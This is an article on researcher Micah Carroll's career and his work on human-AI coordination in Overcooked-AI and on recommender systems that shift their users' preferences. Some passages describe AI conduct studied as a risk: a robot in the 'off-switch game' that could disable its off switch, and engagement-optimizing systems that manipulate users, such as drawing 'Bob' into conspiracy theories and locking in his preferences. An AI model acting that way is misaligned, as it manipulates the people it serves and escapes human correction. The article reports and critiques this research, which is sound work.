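# Micah Carroll: career and research on AI systems that influence people

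## Education, posts and collaborators

Micah Carroll researches how artificial intelligence (AI) systems affect their users. He grew up in Livorno, Italy, earned a statistics degree from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019, and began a PhD in AI there in 2020. By the end of 2025 he was on leave from the PhD and working on OpenAI's safety team. His homepage says he is "probably best known" for his work on collaboration between people and AI, and for Overcooked-AI, a cooking game researchers use to test how well a program works with a partner. His later papers study the risk that a system trained to please people may learn to change what they want or to deceive them.

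All thirteen papers listed on Carroll's homepage have co-authors. Anca Dragan, one of his two doctoral advisers, co-wrote nine, and Stuart Russell, the other, co-wrote three.

### Rewards and policies

Most of Carroll's papers concern reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For example, the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner might give it one point for every gram of dust it picks up. This scoring rule is the reward function. The robot tries different movements, and training strengthens the ones that led to more points. Eventually the robot has a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as when it reaches a wall or its bag is full.

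In symbols, training looks for the policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action the robot takes in it, R is the reward function, and γ is a discount, usually a little below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula for games with several players, where R depends on the players' joint actions. This makes the problem much harder, because the best policy for one player then depends on what the others do, and the designer can't control a person's policy.

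Problems can arise even with one robot and no partner. A robot vacuum scored by the grams of dust it collects can do very well by dumping its dust on the carpet and vacuuming it up again, but its owner wants a clean floor. Russell uses a version of this example in his textbook with Peter Norvig, and the gap between the score and what the owner wants is close to the center of his and his students' work.

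### Berkeley and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at Berkeley where Carroll was first an intern and then a doctoral student. Its early work started from the idea that if designers cannot write down exactly what people want, the machine should treat people's preferences as something it is unsure of and has to learn. CHAI's *Our People* page traces this idea through the work of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student under Dragan, Russell and Pieter Abbeel. In 2016 the four of them set out a formal problem in which a robot learns a person's values while the person cooperates by teaching it. In 2017 they introduced the "off-switch game", in which a person may want to turn a robot off and the robot can disable the switch.

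An invented example shows why uncertainty matters in that game. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, and the owner knows whether the action is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. If the robot were certain the action was worth +10, it would gain nothing by waiting.

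The argument assumes that the owner knows what they want and that what they want stays the same whatever the robot does. Carroll's work on changing preferences does not make the second assumption.

His two advisers came to these questions from different backgrounds. Russell is a computer scientist whose work ranges from probabilistic reasoning to the philosophical foundations of AI, and his textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the standard one in the field. His current concerns include autonomous weapons and the long-term relation between AI and humanity. Dragan trained as a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and runs Berkeley's InterACT Lab, which designs algorithms for robots that work with and around people. These robots have to anticipate what people will do, including how they will react to the robot. Carroll's first papers are much closer to Dragan's subject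 than to Russell's.

Wonderfest, a science-outreach organization, made Carroll one of its Science Envoys for 2022. Its profile of him, *Micah Carroll*, describes him as a second-year PhD student who had earlier been a research intern at CHAI. The internship therefore came before the fall of 2020, when he started his doctorate at Berkeley according to CHAI, but its exact dates are not public. His first major publication came out in 2019, the year he graduated. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the cooking game and appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Carroll was the lead author, and he and his coauthors thank CHAI's researchers for feedback in the acknowledgments. A fellowship from the US National Science Foundation later supported his PhD.

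Carroll was soon supervising others. Nathan Miller, a Berkeley undergraduate, worked with him as an intern at CHAI, as did Davis Foote, who had left Google Brain in late 2019. Foote and Carroll worked on recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees. They asked whether such software would end up manipulating users if it was trained by reinforcement learning to keep them engaged over the long term. Foote was later second author on Carroll's 2024 paper about preferences that an AI system can influence.

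### Microsoft Research and Uni[MASK]

Carroll has also worked at Microsoft Research, according to his Center for Human-Compatible AI biography, which gives no dates or job title. He has published with Microsoft researchers as well. His 2021 paper with Knott had seven authors, three of them at Microsoft, and *Uni[MASK]*, which he and his co-authors presented at NeurIPS in 2022, had eleven, six of them at Microsoft.

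*Uni[MASK]* (Carroll, Paradise and colleagues, 2022) gives Carroll's affiliation as UC Berkeley alone, as does a workshop version from that April, *Towards Flexible Inference in Sequential Decision Problems via Bidirectional Transformers* (Carroll, Lin and colleagues, 2022). Affiliations are unreliable evidence of where the work was done, though, as another author, Stephanie Milani, appears under Microsoft Research in the workshop version and under Carnegie Mellon in the full paper. The acknowledgments thank Microsoft's games team in Cambridge for discussions. The likeliest origin is an internship, since doctoral students often spend a summer at a company's laboratory and publish the result, but this is a guess.

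The paper's idea comes from language models. BERT, a 2018 model, learned by filling in words that its trainers had blanked out of sentences. Carroll and colleagues did the same with records of behavior, each a sequence of situations and actions (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on). The task depends on what they blank out. When they hide the next action, filling it in amounts to imitating whoever produced the record. When they also reveal the final situation, filling in the action amounts to acting toward a goal. When they hide the beginning, filling it in means working out how the agent got where it is.

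Researchers had usually trained a separate model for each of these tasks. Carroll and colleagues trained one model on all of them at once by using random blanks. The first test was a four-by-four grid where an agent has to fetch a key and go through a locked door. A ten-step record of this allows about two million patterns of blanks, so the model's training had hardly ever included the exact pattern used in the test. It still made smaller prediction errors than the single-task models on half of the tasks. After further training on each task (fine-tuning), it outperformed them on all but plain imitation.

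The approach did less well on the second test, steering a moving point through a maze. With the last five steps as input, the model trained on random blanks scored 2.19 at imitation, compared with 2.66 for the specialist. Fine-tuning raised its score to 2.67, about the same as the specialist's. With ten steps, the fine-tuned model scored 2.55 and the specialist 2.47, but another design that reads a sequence only from left to right, as GPT models do, reached 2.74. The evidence supports random blanks as a first stage of training more strongly than it supports using one model for every task.

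The records in the first test came from a simulated agent that makes occasional mistakes, and those in the second came from a control program with added noise, so neither test used records of real people. But imitating recorded behavior is also a standard way to build a human model, a program that acts as a person would, and Carroll had been training AI partners with such models since 2019.

### The move to OpenAI

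Carroll moved to OpenAI in 2025, most probably by the middle of the year. On 13 June, The New York Times (2025) published an article about people who had been drawn into delusions by conversations with chatbots. eWeek's summary of the article, *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, calls Carroll a Berkeley PhD candidate "and now an employee at OpenAI", and cites him on an experiment with chatbots and vulnerable users. Such summaries tend to appear within days, which would put him at the company by about June, but there is no public start date to confirm this.

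Firmer evidence comes from Carroll's mentor profile at MATS, a training program that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. As of December 2025, the profile, titled *Micah Carroll*, lists him as a Member of Technical Staff on OpenAI's safety team and "on leave" from the Berkeley PhD. It lists his interests as deception by AI systems, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise work that is too long or too difficult to check directly) and monitorability (roughly, how easily an observer can tell what a model is doing).

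His homepage seems to contradict this, because in January 2026 it still introduced him as a fifth-year PhD student and didn't mention OpenAI. He had probably stopped updating it. A student who started in fall 2020 would be in the fifth year from fall 2024 to summer 2025, and the homepage's publication list also ends in 2024. Earlier profiles are consistent with the same start date. *Micah Carroll*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's author page at Columbia University, describes him as a fourth-year student working on recommender systems, which would date it to 2023 or early 2024.

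It is unclear whether he has returned to his doctorate, finished it or dropped it. CHAI's website still listed him as a current PhD student in September 2026, but this is weak evidence because the page keeps many old entries. As of December 2026, there is no public confirmation that he has completed a dissertation or taken a new role since the MATS profile.

### Collaborators

Apart from Dragan, Rohin Shah was the main collaborator of the first period. He had begun his Berkeley PhD on the automatic writing of programs, and joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe AI mattered. His thesis work was on systems that learn to assist a user without knowing at the start what the user wants. He and Carroll wrote the 2019 cooking-game paper with Dragan and four others, and both worked on a 2021 paper about testing such agents, led by Paul Knott of the University of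 Nottingham. By then Shah had finished at Berkeley. He went on to work on safety at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Around 2021 Carroll turned to recommender systems, and his co-authors changed too. Hadfield-Menell, by then a professor at MIT, joined him, Russell and Dragan on a 2022 paper about software that shifts its users' preferences. Carroll also worked with Smitha Milli, another Berkeley doctoral student, on how Twitter's ranking algorithm affects its readers. The project was more Milli's than his, and she is the first author of the 2023 paper, with Carroll second. Milli later joined Meta's research division.

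A third group of collaborators formed outside Berkeley. In 2023, Carroll and Alan Chan jointly led a paper on what it would mean to call an AI system manipulative, written with Henry Ashton and David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal whose interests range from the gaming of reward functions to the risk of human extinction. That same year, Chan led a broader paper, also with Krueger, on the harms of increasingly autonomous algorithms. Carroll presumably had a smaller part in it, since he is listed tenth of 22 authors.

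Marcus Williams is among Carroll's most recent collaborators. He was lead author on the 2024 study of chatbots trained on their users' feedback, and his co-authors included Carroll and Dragan. eWeek cited Carroll on the experiment in 2025.

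## Teaching AI agents to cooperate with people

Carroll's early research with Shah and Dragan studied how to train a program to work well with a person it has never met. They wanted a task that people and programs can't do well without coordinating. Existing test environments had no such task, so they built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*.

Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Both cooks earn 20 points for each soup served, and nothing else earns points. At every time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it, for example by picking up an onion.

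*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* uses five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soups. Coordination Ring is a loop, where cooks walking in opposite directions collide. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the middle counter is faster than carrying them around it.

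### Why self-play can fail

In 2019, a common way to train a game-playing agent was self-play, in which the agent plays with copies of itself. Self-play and closely related methods had produced programs that did well against human experts at Go, StarCraft and Dota.

In those games, a person's mistakes only help the agent. Carroll and his co-authors give a small example in which the agent picks a move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent. When the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In a cooperative version, the agent picks a move that would be worth 8 points if its partner responded perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

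Cooperation can also fail when neither partner makes a mistake. Suppose two cooks meet in a corridor wide enough for only one. If exactly one of them goes first, they deliver their soup and score 20. If both go, they block each other, and if both wait, neither gets through, so either way they score 0. An agent trained by self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner, might learn the rule that the cook coming from the left goes first. The pair then always scores 20, so further training changes nothing. Another training run could just as easily produce the opposite rule, which works equally well between copies. But if the two agents are paired with each other, both go when the first agent is on the left and both wait when it is on the right, so they always score 0.

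Suppose a person comes from the right, and people coming from the right go first 80% of the time. The first agent goes anyway and scores 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. An agent that had learned this habit would wait and score 0.8 × 20 = 16 on average.

Something similar happened in Coordination Ring. For any given part of the job, the self-play agents usually allowed for movement in only one direction, clockwise or counterclockwise. They often kept walking into people until the people gave way.

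### Training with a model of a person

To fix this, the researchers gave the agent a more human partner during training. They recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and recorded them playing in pairs. After throwing out very poor games, they had 12 to 17 for each kitchen. They split these in half and trained a human model on each half by behavior cloning, which means learning to predict the action a player took in each situation. They used one model as the training partner and the other as a stand-in for a real person in tests. The models sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

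They then trained a new agent by reinforcement learning with the first model as its partner. At first, in most kitchens, the agent failed to learn to cook well and left the human model to earn the points. Starting with self-play and gradually bringing in the human model fixed this.

They compared this human-aware agent with one trained by self-play, one trained in a small population of three agents, and the imitation model itself. In simulated games of 400 steps, the self-play and population agents did very well when paired with themselves, but struggled even to match the imitation model when paired with the stand-in for a person. The human-aware agent scored higher than they did with the stand-in, but lower than an agent trained directly with it. A planning program's performance depended heavily on its human model. It played well with the exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops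 with the slightly different one.

In the test with real people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead over self-play was statistically significant (p = .01), but the researchers had excluded 41 games that were incomplete or in which the person seemed not to be trying. With the latter included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (p = .06), while the lead over the population agent remained significant. With only about 20 people per agent, this is moderate evidence.

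The gains were weakest in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the human models were poor, so the agent had trained with a partner that behaved differently from real people. Real people also adapted in a way the human model could not. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents would take only one route to deliver soup, and people learned to keep out of the way.

Another possible explanation is that the human model helped only because it behaved more randomly than a copy of the agent, and so exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and his co-authors thought this unlikely, but did not rule it out. They had trained each agent in one kitchen, and suggested training a single agent in many different kitchens, where self-play might have to produce more general ways of cooperating.

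### Testing for rare failures

The 2019 agents could fail in situations that a person would handle. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the released agents in Cramped Room with plates left on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, and others kept putting down and picking up the same onion.

An average score can hide rare failures. Suppose an agent normally scores 200 but scores 0 in one game out of 1,000. Its average is 199.8, and a test of 60 games has a 94% chance of missing the failure. Over 100,000 games, the agent would fail about 100 times. Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness by having people play with their agents, but people differed so much that the test would have needed a huge sample.

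They instead used unit tests, which programmers use to check that software gives the right output for an unusual input. Each test put the agent in a situation where the right action is obvious to a person, and checked whether the agent took it within a time limit. Some tests changed the kitchen, for example by leaving a finished soup on a counter. Others used an unusual partner, such as one that blocked the onion supply. If the partner stood still, as if the player had left the keyboard, the agent was supposed to take over its jobs. The researchers ran each test 50 times from different starting positions, because small irrelevant changes can alter what a trained agent does.

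No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program scored 86% on the tests with unusual kitchens and 95% on those with unusual partners, so higher scores were possible.

When Knott and colleagues started practice games from situations in recorded human play, test scores rose in almost every category, but the average reward stayed the same or fell. A developer looking only at reward would have dropped the idea. Training with 20 imitation models instead of one improved both measures. Training with a varied set of planning programs did not help and often hurt, which surprised the researchers. They suspected that so much variety made the task too hard to learn.

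All the partners in these experiments were simulated, so it remains unknown whether agents that pass more tests are better partners for people.

### Doing without human data

Researchers have written over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Much of this work tries to avoid recording people. In an early example, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a group of self-play agents taken from different stages of their training. Such a group can include beginners and experts, and agents that follow opposite rules in the corridor. An agent that encounters both rules has to watch which one its partner is following.

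In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues ran essentially the experiment that the 2019 paper had suggested. Their agent trained only with itself, but in kitchens from a generator that can make about 10^17 of them. They then tested it with 80 people in two kitchens it had not seen in training, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It scored higher than an agent trained with a crowd in those two kitchens, but lower than E3T, which had also trained there, using self-play with a partly random partner. Yet people rated the new agent as the better partner, and it bumped into them less often.

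In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety by training a crowd of partners across many kitchens, then training a new agent with that crowd, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it couldn't do well without anticipating its partner. In tests with 73 people in the same two kitchens, it outscored agents trained with five other methods, including the one from Jha and colleagues. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it usually dropped its onion in the nearest pot when its simulated partner was well trained, but with a beginner it tended to go to another pot where the onion would complete a soup.

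Recordings of people therefore no longer seem necessary for training a good partner in this game, but they might still help, since neither study compared its agent with one trained on human play. Researchers also still use recordings for testing. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports tests with models trained on human play and with 40 people. Its agents generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents.

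### What the score measures

Gessler and colleagues doubt that the original game tests cooperation much. They trained ten agents separately by self-play and paired each with the others. Then they repeated the training, but started practice games from positions that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still practiced only with itself, so the agents could not agree on shared rules. The table gives average scores.

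| Kitchen | With its own copy | With another agent | With another agent, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, agents lost almost nothing by playing with an unfamiliar agent. In the other three, varied starts recovered most of the loss. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the agents had failed mainly because they were in unfamiliar positions, which supports the explanation that Carroll and his co-authors had thought unlikely.

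Their conclusion is a little too strong for Coordination Ring, where varied starts also raised the agent's score with a copy of itself, to 269, so a gap of 71 points remained. All the partners were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the trouble with real people has the same cause.

Their new version of the game limits what each cook can see, and sometimes shows the recipe to only one of them. In one simple kitchen of this kind, self-play agents scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with other agents. Varied starts raised the score with other agents only to −17. The agents had developed private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that agents from other training runs had not learned.

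Other researchers have kept the original game but used harder versions of it. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) uses only two complex kitchens, and *NestRL* (2026) uses a version with several recipes in which the cooks have to work together.

Even in a hard kitchen, the team's score may not show how the work gets done. Jha and colleagues point out that an agent can score well by forcing the person to adapt to it, or by doing nearly everything itself. In an experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people working with an AI tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the AI, with no visible effect on the score. Some newer cooking tests have no independent partner. In *DuoCook* (2026), one model controls both cooks, so the test measures planning and dividing work rather than understanding someone else.

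Nearly all of this research assumes that both cooks want the same thing and that their goal doesn't change. In Overcooked-AI, the reward function gives both players 20 points per soup throughout the game. This let Carroll and his co-authors study coordination without having to work out what the person wanted. Some participants did want something else, though. They mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it, and their games were among those the researchers removed.

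## When AI systems change what people want

What people see on a recommender system today can affect what they want tomorrow, so their goals are not fixed, unlike those of the cooks in Overcooked-AI. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues asked how a company could predict this effect before releasing a new recommender, and how it could limit the effect.

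### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click gains little by changing its users' tastes. One trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over months can also increase engagement by changing those tastes, because some are easier to serve than others. For example, there may be more videos on one subject, or devoted fans may click more than people with mild interests.

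Suppose a user with broad interests clicks five items a day, and a user obsessed with politics clicks eight. A recommender pushes political items at the first user for ten days, and the user clicks only three a day in that time, so it loses 20 clicks. If the user then becomes obsessed with politics, the recommender gains three extra clicks a day and is ahead after another week, even if nobody at the company intended to change the user's interests.

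A company's records contain the items it showed and the ones people chose, but not their preferences. Carroll and his co-authors therefore trained a model to predict a person's next preferences from their history of items shown and chosen. The training favored predictions that made the person's actual next choice likely. To test a new recommender, they had it pick a list of items, used the model to simulate the user's choice, added both to the history and repeated the process.

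A prediction doesn't tell the company whether a change is bad. The researchers did not try to define bad changes. They picked two reference points that they trusted somewhat: the preferences a person started with, and the ones the person would have developed with random recommendations. They then trained the recommender to maximize the sum of three scores for each chosen item x_t:

u_t · x_t + u_0 · x_t + u_t^random · x_t

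u_t is the user's current preferences, u_0 is their initial preferences, and u_t^random is the preferences they would have under random recommendations. Each product measures how engaging the item is to someone with those preferences. A recommender that makes users obsessed with politics scores high on the first term and low on the other two.

The experiments used simulated users who began with similar tastes. The researchers made users' choices more predictable when they held certain other tastes, which created an incentive to move users toward those tastes. The table gives average totals over ten steps.

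| Engagement measured by | One-step recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but people were choosing things that would not have interested them earlier. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%, which is more than the paper's "slightly lower" suggests. The penalized recommender scored high in the last two rows partly because the researchers trained it on those same measures.

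Carroll and colleagues calculated these results using the true rules that governed the simulated users. When they used their learned model instead, it still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But it gave the unpenalized recommender a combined score of 7.17, more than double the true 3.36, and so greatly overrated the recommender that most needed flagging. The study shows that the method can work where manipulation is rewarded, but it can't show how much real recommenders change people.

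Carroll's work with Smitha Milli did involve real users. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked the person about every tweet in random order. An earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. Compared with the latest tweets, the algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17). Readers wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06),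 but its political tweets less (−0.18). Ranking by what readers said they wanted reduced the anger, but it also removed tweets from the other political side. The audit is evidence that people click on things they don't want. It looked at each feed at a single moment, so it isn't evidence that the feed changes what people want. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that the gap between what people click on and what they want might grow because Democrats reply to posts that conflict with their values and the algorithm learns from the replies to show them more such posts, though this explanation still needs a causal test.

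### A model in which the person can change

The penalty in the recommender study depended on choosing which preferences to trust. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines that choice. In its opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow.

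The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process (MDP), has one reward function, so it has no place for this problem. The researchers extended it to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations in the outside world, and A is the set of actions the AI can take. Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in, where each θ covers whatever affects their judgment, including beliefs and emotions. T gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind, given the current ones and the AI's action. R_θ gives the score the person would assign to a step if they were in state of mind θ, even if they are in a different state of mind when the step happens. This means a person can object now to being manipulated later, even if they would be happy about it at that point.

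A policy is optimal for θ if it maximizes the expected sum of R_θ over the whole interaction. If no policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach, the researchers call the problem normatively ambiguous. Solving such a problem requires deciding whose judgment counts.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" measures influence against an AI that always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence of their reward functions, θ_0, θ_1, θ_2 and so on, from what they would be under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. The definition includes influence that is only a side effect of what the AI is aiming at.

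### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob originally values the content at −100 and the AI doing nothing at +10. After seeing the content, he values more of it at +100 and the AI doing nothing at −100. If the AI then does nothing, Bob goes back to his original preferences.

The AI could maximize "real-time reward", which scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment. A recommender trained on clicks does roughly this, since people click on what they want at the time. Over one step, doing nothing earns 10 and showing conspiracy content earns −100. Over two steps, the totals are 20 and −100 + 100 = 0. Over three, they are 30 and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the policy with the highest real-time reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Each further step widens the gap by 90.

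Scoring everything by the preferences Bob had at the start protects him only if the AI meets him before he changes. If it meets him afterward, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, and to try to draw him back to them if he somehow recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because the AI has kept him in a state where he gives the same answer.

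Scoring by a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that scores by his initial preference encourages him to become a poet and keeps him in that life, even though he then rates every step at −10.

The researchers give a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, which makes it harder to say that a person's original preferences are simply the right ones. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only the numbers can't do both.

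### Short and long horizons

Bob was safe when the AI looked only one or two steps ahead, which suggests keeping the optimization horizon short. A short horizon rules out plans that need many steps and leaves less time for later gains to make up for an early loss. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of DR-MDPs in which the person can change only once and can't change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

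Looking further ahead can help a system avoid clickbait. Suppose a system earns 5 points each time it shows ordinary news and 8 for a clickbait headline, but clickbait leaves the reader so disillusioned that everything shown afterward earns 1. (The numbers are invented, but the paper has an example of this kind.) A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait, while one that looks two steps ahead picks news, because two steps of news earn 10 points and starting with clickbait earns at most 9. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system with a longer horizon may also learn how to make people addicted, which a one-step system couldn't plan.

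It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, choosing the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. If the company keeps retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate, it ends up with the same policy as a system trained for the long term.

### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose judgment counts. The table shows what each recommends for Derek, and for Bob if he starts with his original preferences, over at least three steps.

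| Objective | What scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences at that moment | Show conspiracies | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Preferences at the end | Show conspiracies | Push him into poetry |
| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Preferences he would have had without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
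| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, with any influence forbidden | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All preferences he could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

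Final reward is the most dangerous because the AI can ignore every objection the person had along the way. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles it, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. The resemblance is loose and depends on several simplifying assumptions.

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that for every θ in Θ

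E_π[Σ R_θ] ≥ E_noop[Σ R_θ]

In words, the policy π must do at least as well as inaction ("noop", for "no operation") by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other can improve on for one state of mind without doing worse for another. This allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had proposed a similar test for nudges, under which the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

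The veto makes the AI extremely cautious. By Bob's original preferences, each conspiracy item leaves him 110 points worse off than inaction would, so the AI can't show him any. Diana's numbers are the same, so the AI can't nudge her either. The veto also applies to preferences that the AI could produce in someone but never would. If a therapy chatbot could make someone despise therapy, it would have to satisfy that hypothetical version of the person too. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only policy that passes, and suggest that developers in that position ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a conspiracy feed, but less so for an exercise coach.

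### Objections and replies

One objection is that Bob's numbers are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so terrible, the original Bob should have scored it at −1,000 or lower, enough to outweigh the later gains. The researchers reply that the changed Bob could then raise his own scores, the original Bob could lower his further, and so on. Adding up the scores of different selves also assumes that they use the same scale.

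They give a stronger example against real-time reward. Suppose that inaction is worth 5 and influence 0 by a person's original preferences, while inaction is worth 25 and influence 20 by the changed preferences. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favors influence, even though the person would prefer inaction under either set of preferences.

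The examples are also very small. When a reviewer asked for a more realistic one, the researchers returned to Overcooked. In their version, the player comes to enjoy whichever job they do more often, and each soup takes three onions but only one plate. A robot maximizing real-time reward would block the plates until the player took up onions, which offer more chances for enjoyment. A robot following the player's initial preference for plates would keep the player away from onions, even when handling onions would raise the score. This is a thought experiment, and nobody trained the robots. Such examples show that each objective can fail, which is all the paper claims for them, but they don't show how often this would happen.

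The do-nothing baseline is harder to defend because it isn't obvious what a news feed that does nothing would show. The 2022 study used random recommendations, and the Twitter audit used the latest tweets from accounts people follow. But Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm also affects whom people follow, so even that baseline contains some of its influence. Carroll and colleagues reply that the baseline is still useful in theory, and that developers should be especially careful wherever they can't define inaction. This is sensible, but it leaves ParetoUD without a clear test in the settings where people most need one.

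A more technical objection is that the DR-MDP is unnecessary, since one could include the person's preferences in the description of the situation and use an ordinary MDP. The researchers agree that this is possible, and prove that an ordinary MDP can express any chosen objective if each state includes the full history. But someone still has to choose the objective, and the ordinary version is most naturally read as scoring each step by the person's current preferences, which is the same as real-time reward.

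### Whether preferences are the right target

With Zhi-Xuan and other colleagues, Carroll also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a broader critique of the idea that AI should satisfy preferences. The paper rejects four common assumptions: that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximize expected utility, that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

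Their criticism of the first assumption applies to Carroll's own earlier work. Researchers often suppose that people choose an option c with probability

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where U is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. The simulated users in the 2022 study chose items by a rule of this kind. Real people make systematic mistakes that the formula treats as random noise, so a system that relies on it can take a habit for a wish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that preferences are not basic. People construct them from reasons and values, and may have no single scale on which to compare, say, a career with a friendship.

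They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. This would help with Bob and Diana, because a standard for personal trainers could allow a nudge to exercise, and a standard for news services could forbid drawing people into conspiracy theories, whatever the numbers are. But it would also move the difficulty to the negotiation, since people whom AI systems have already influenced would help write the standards. They present the paper as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument, and they don't work out how people would reach such an agreement.

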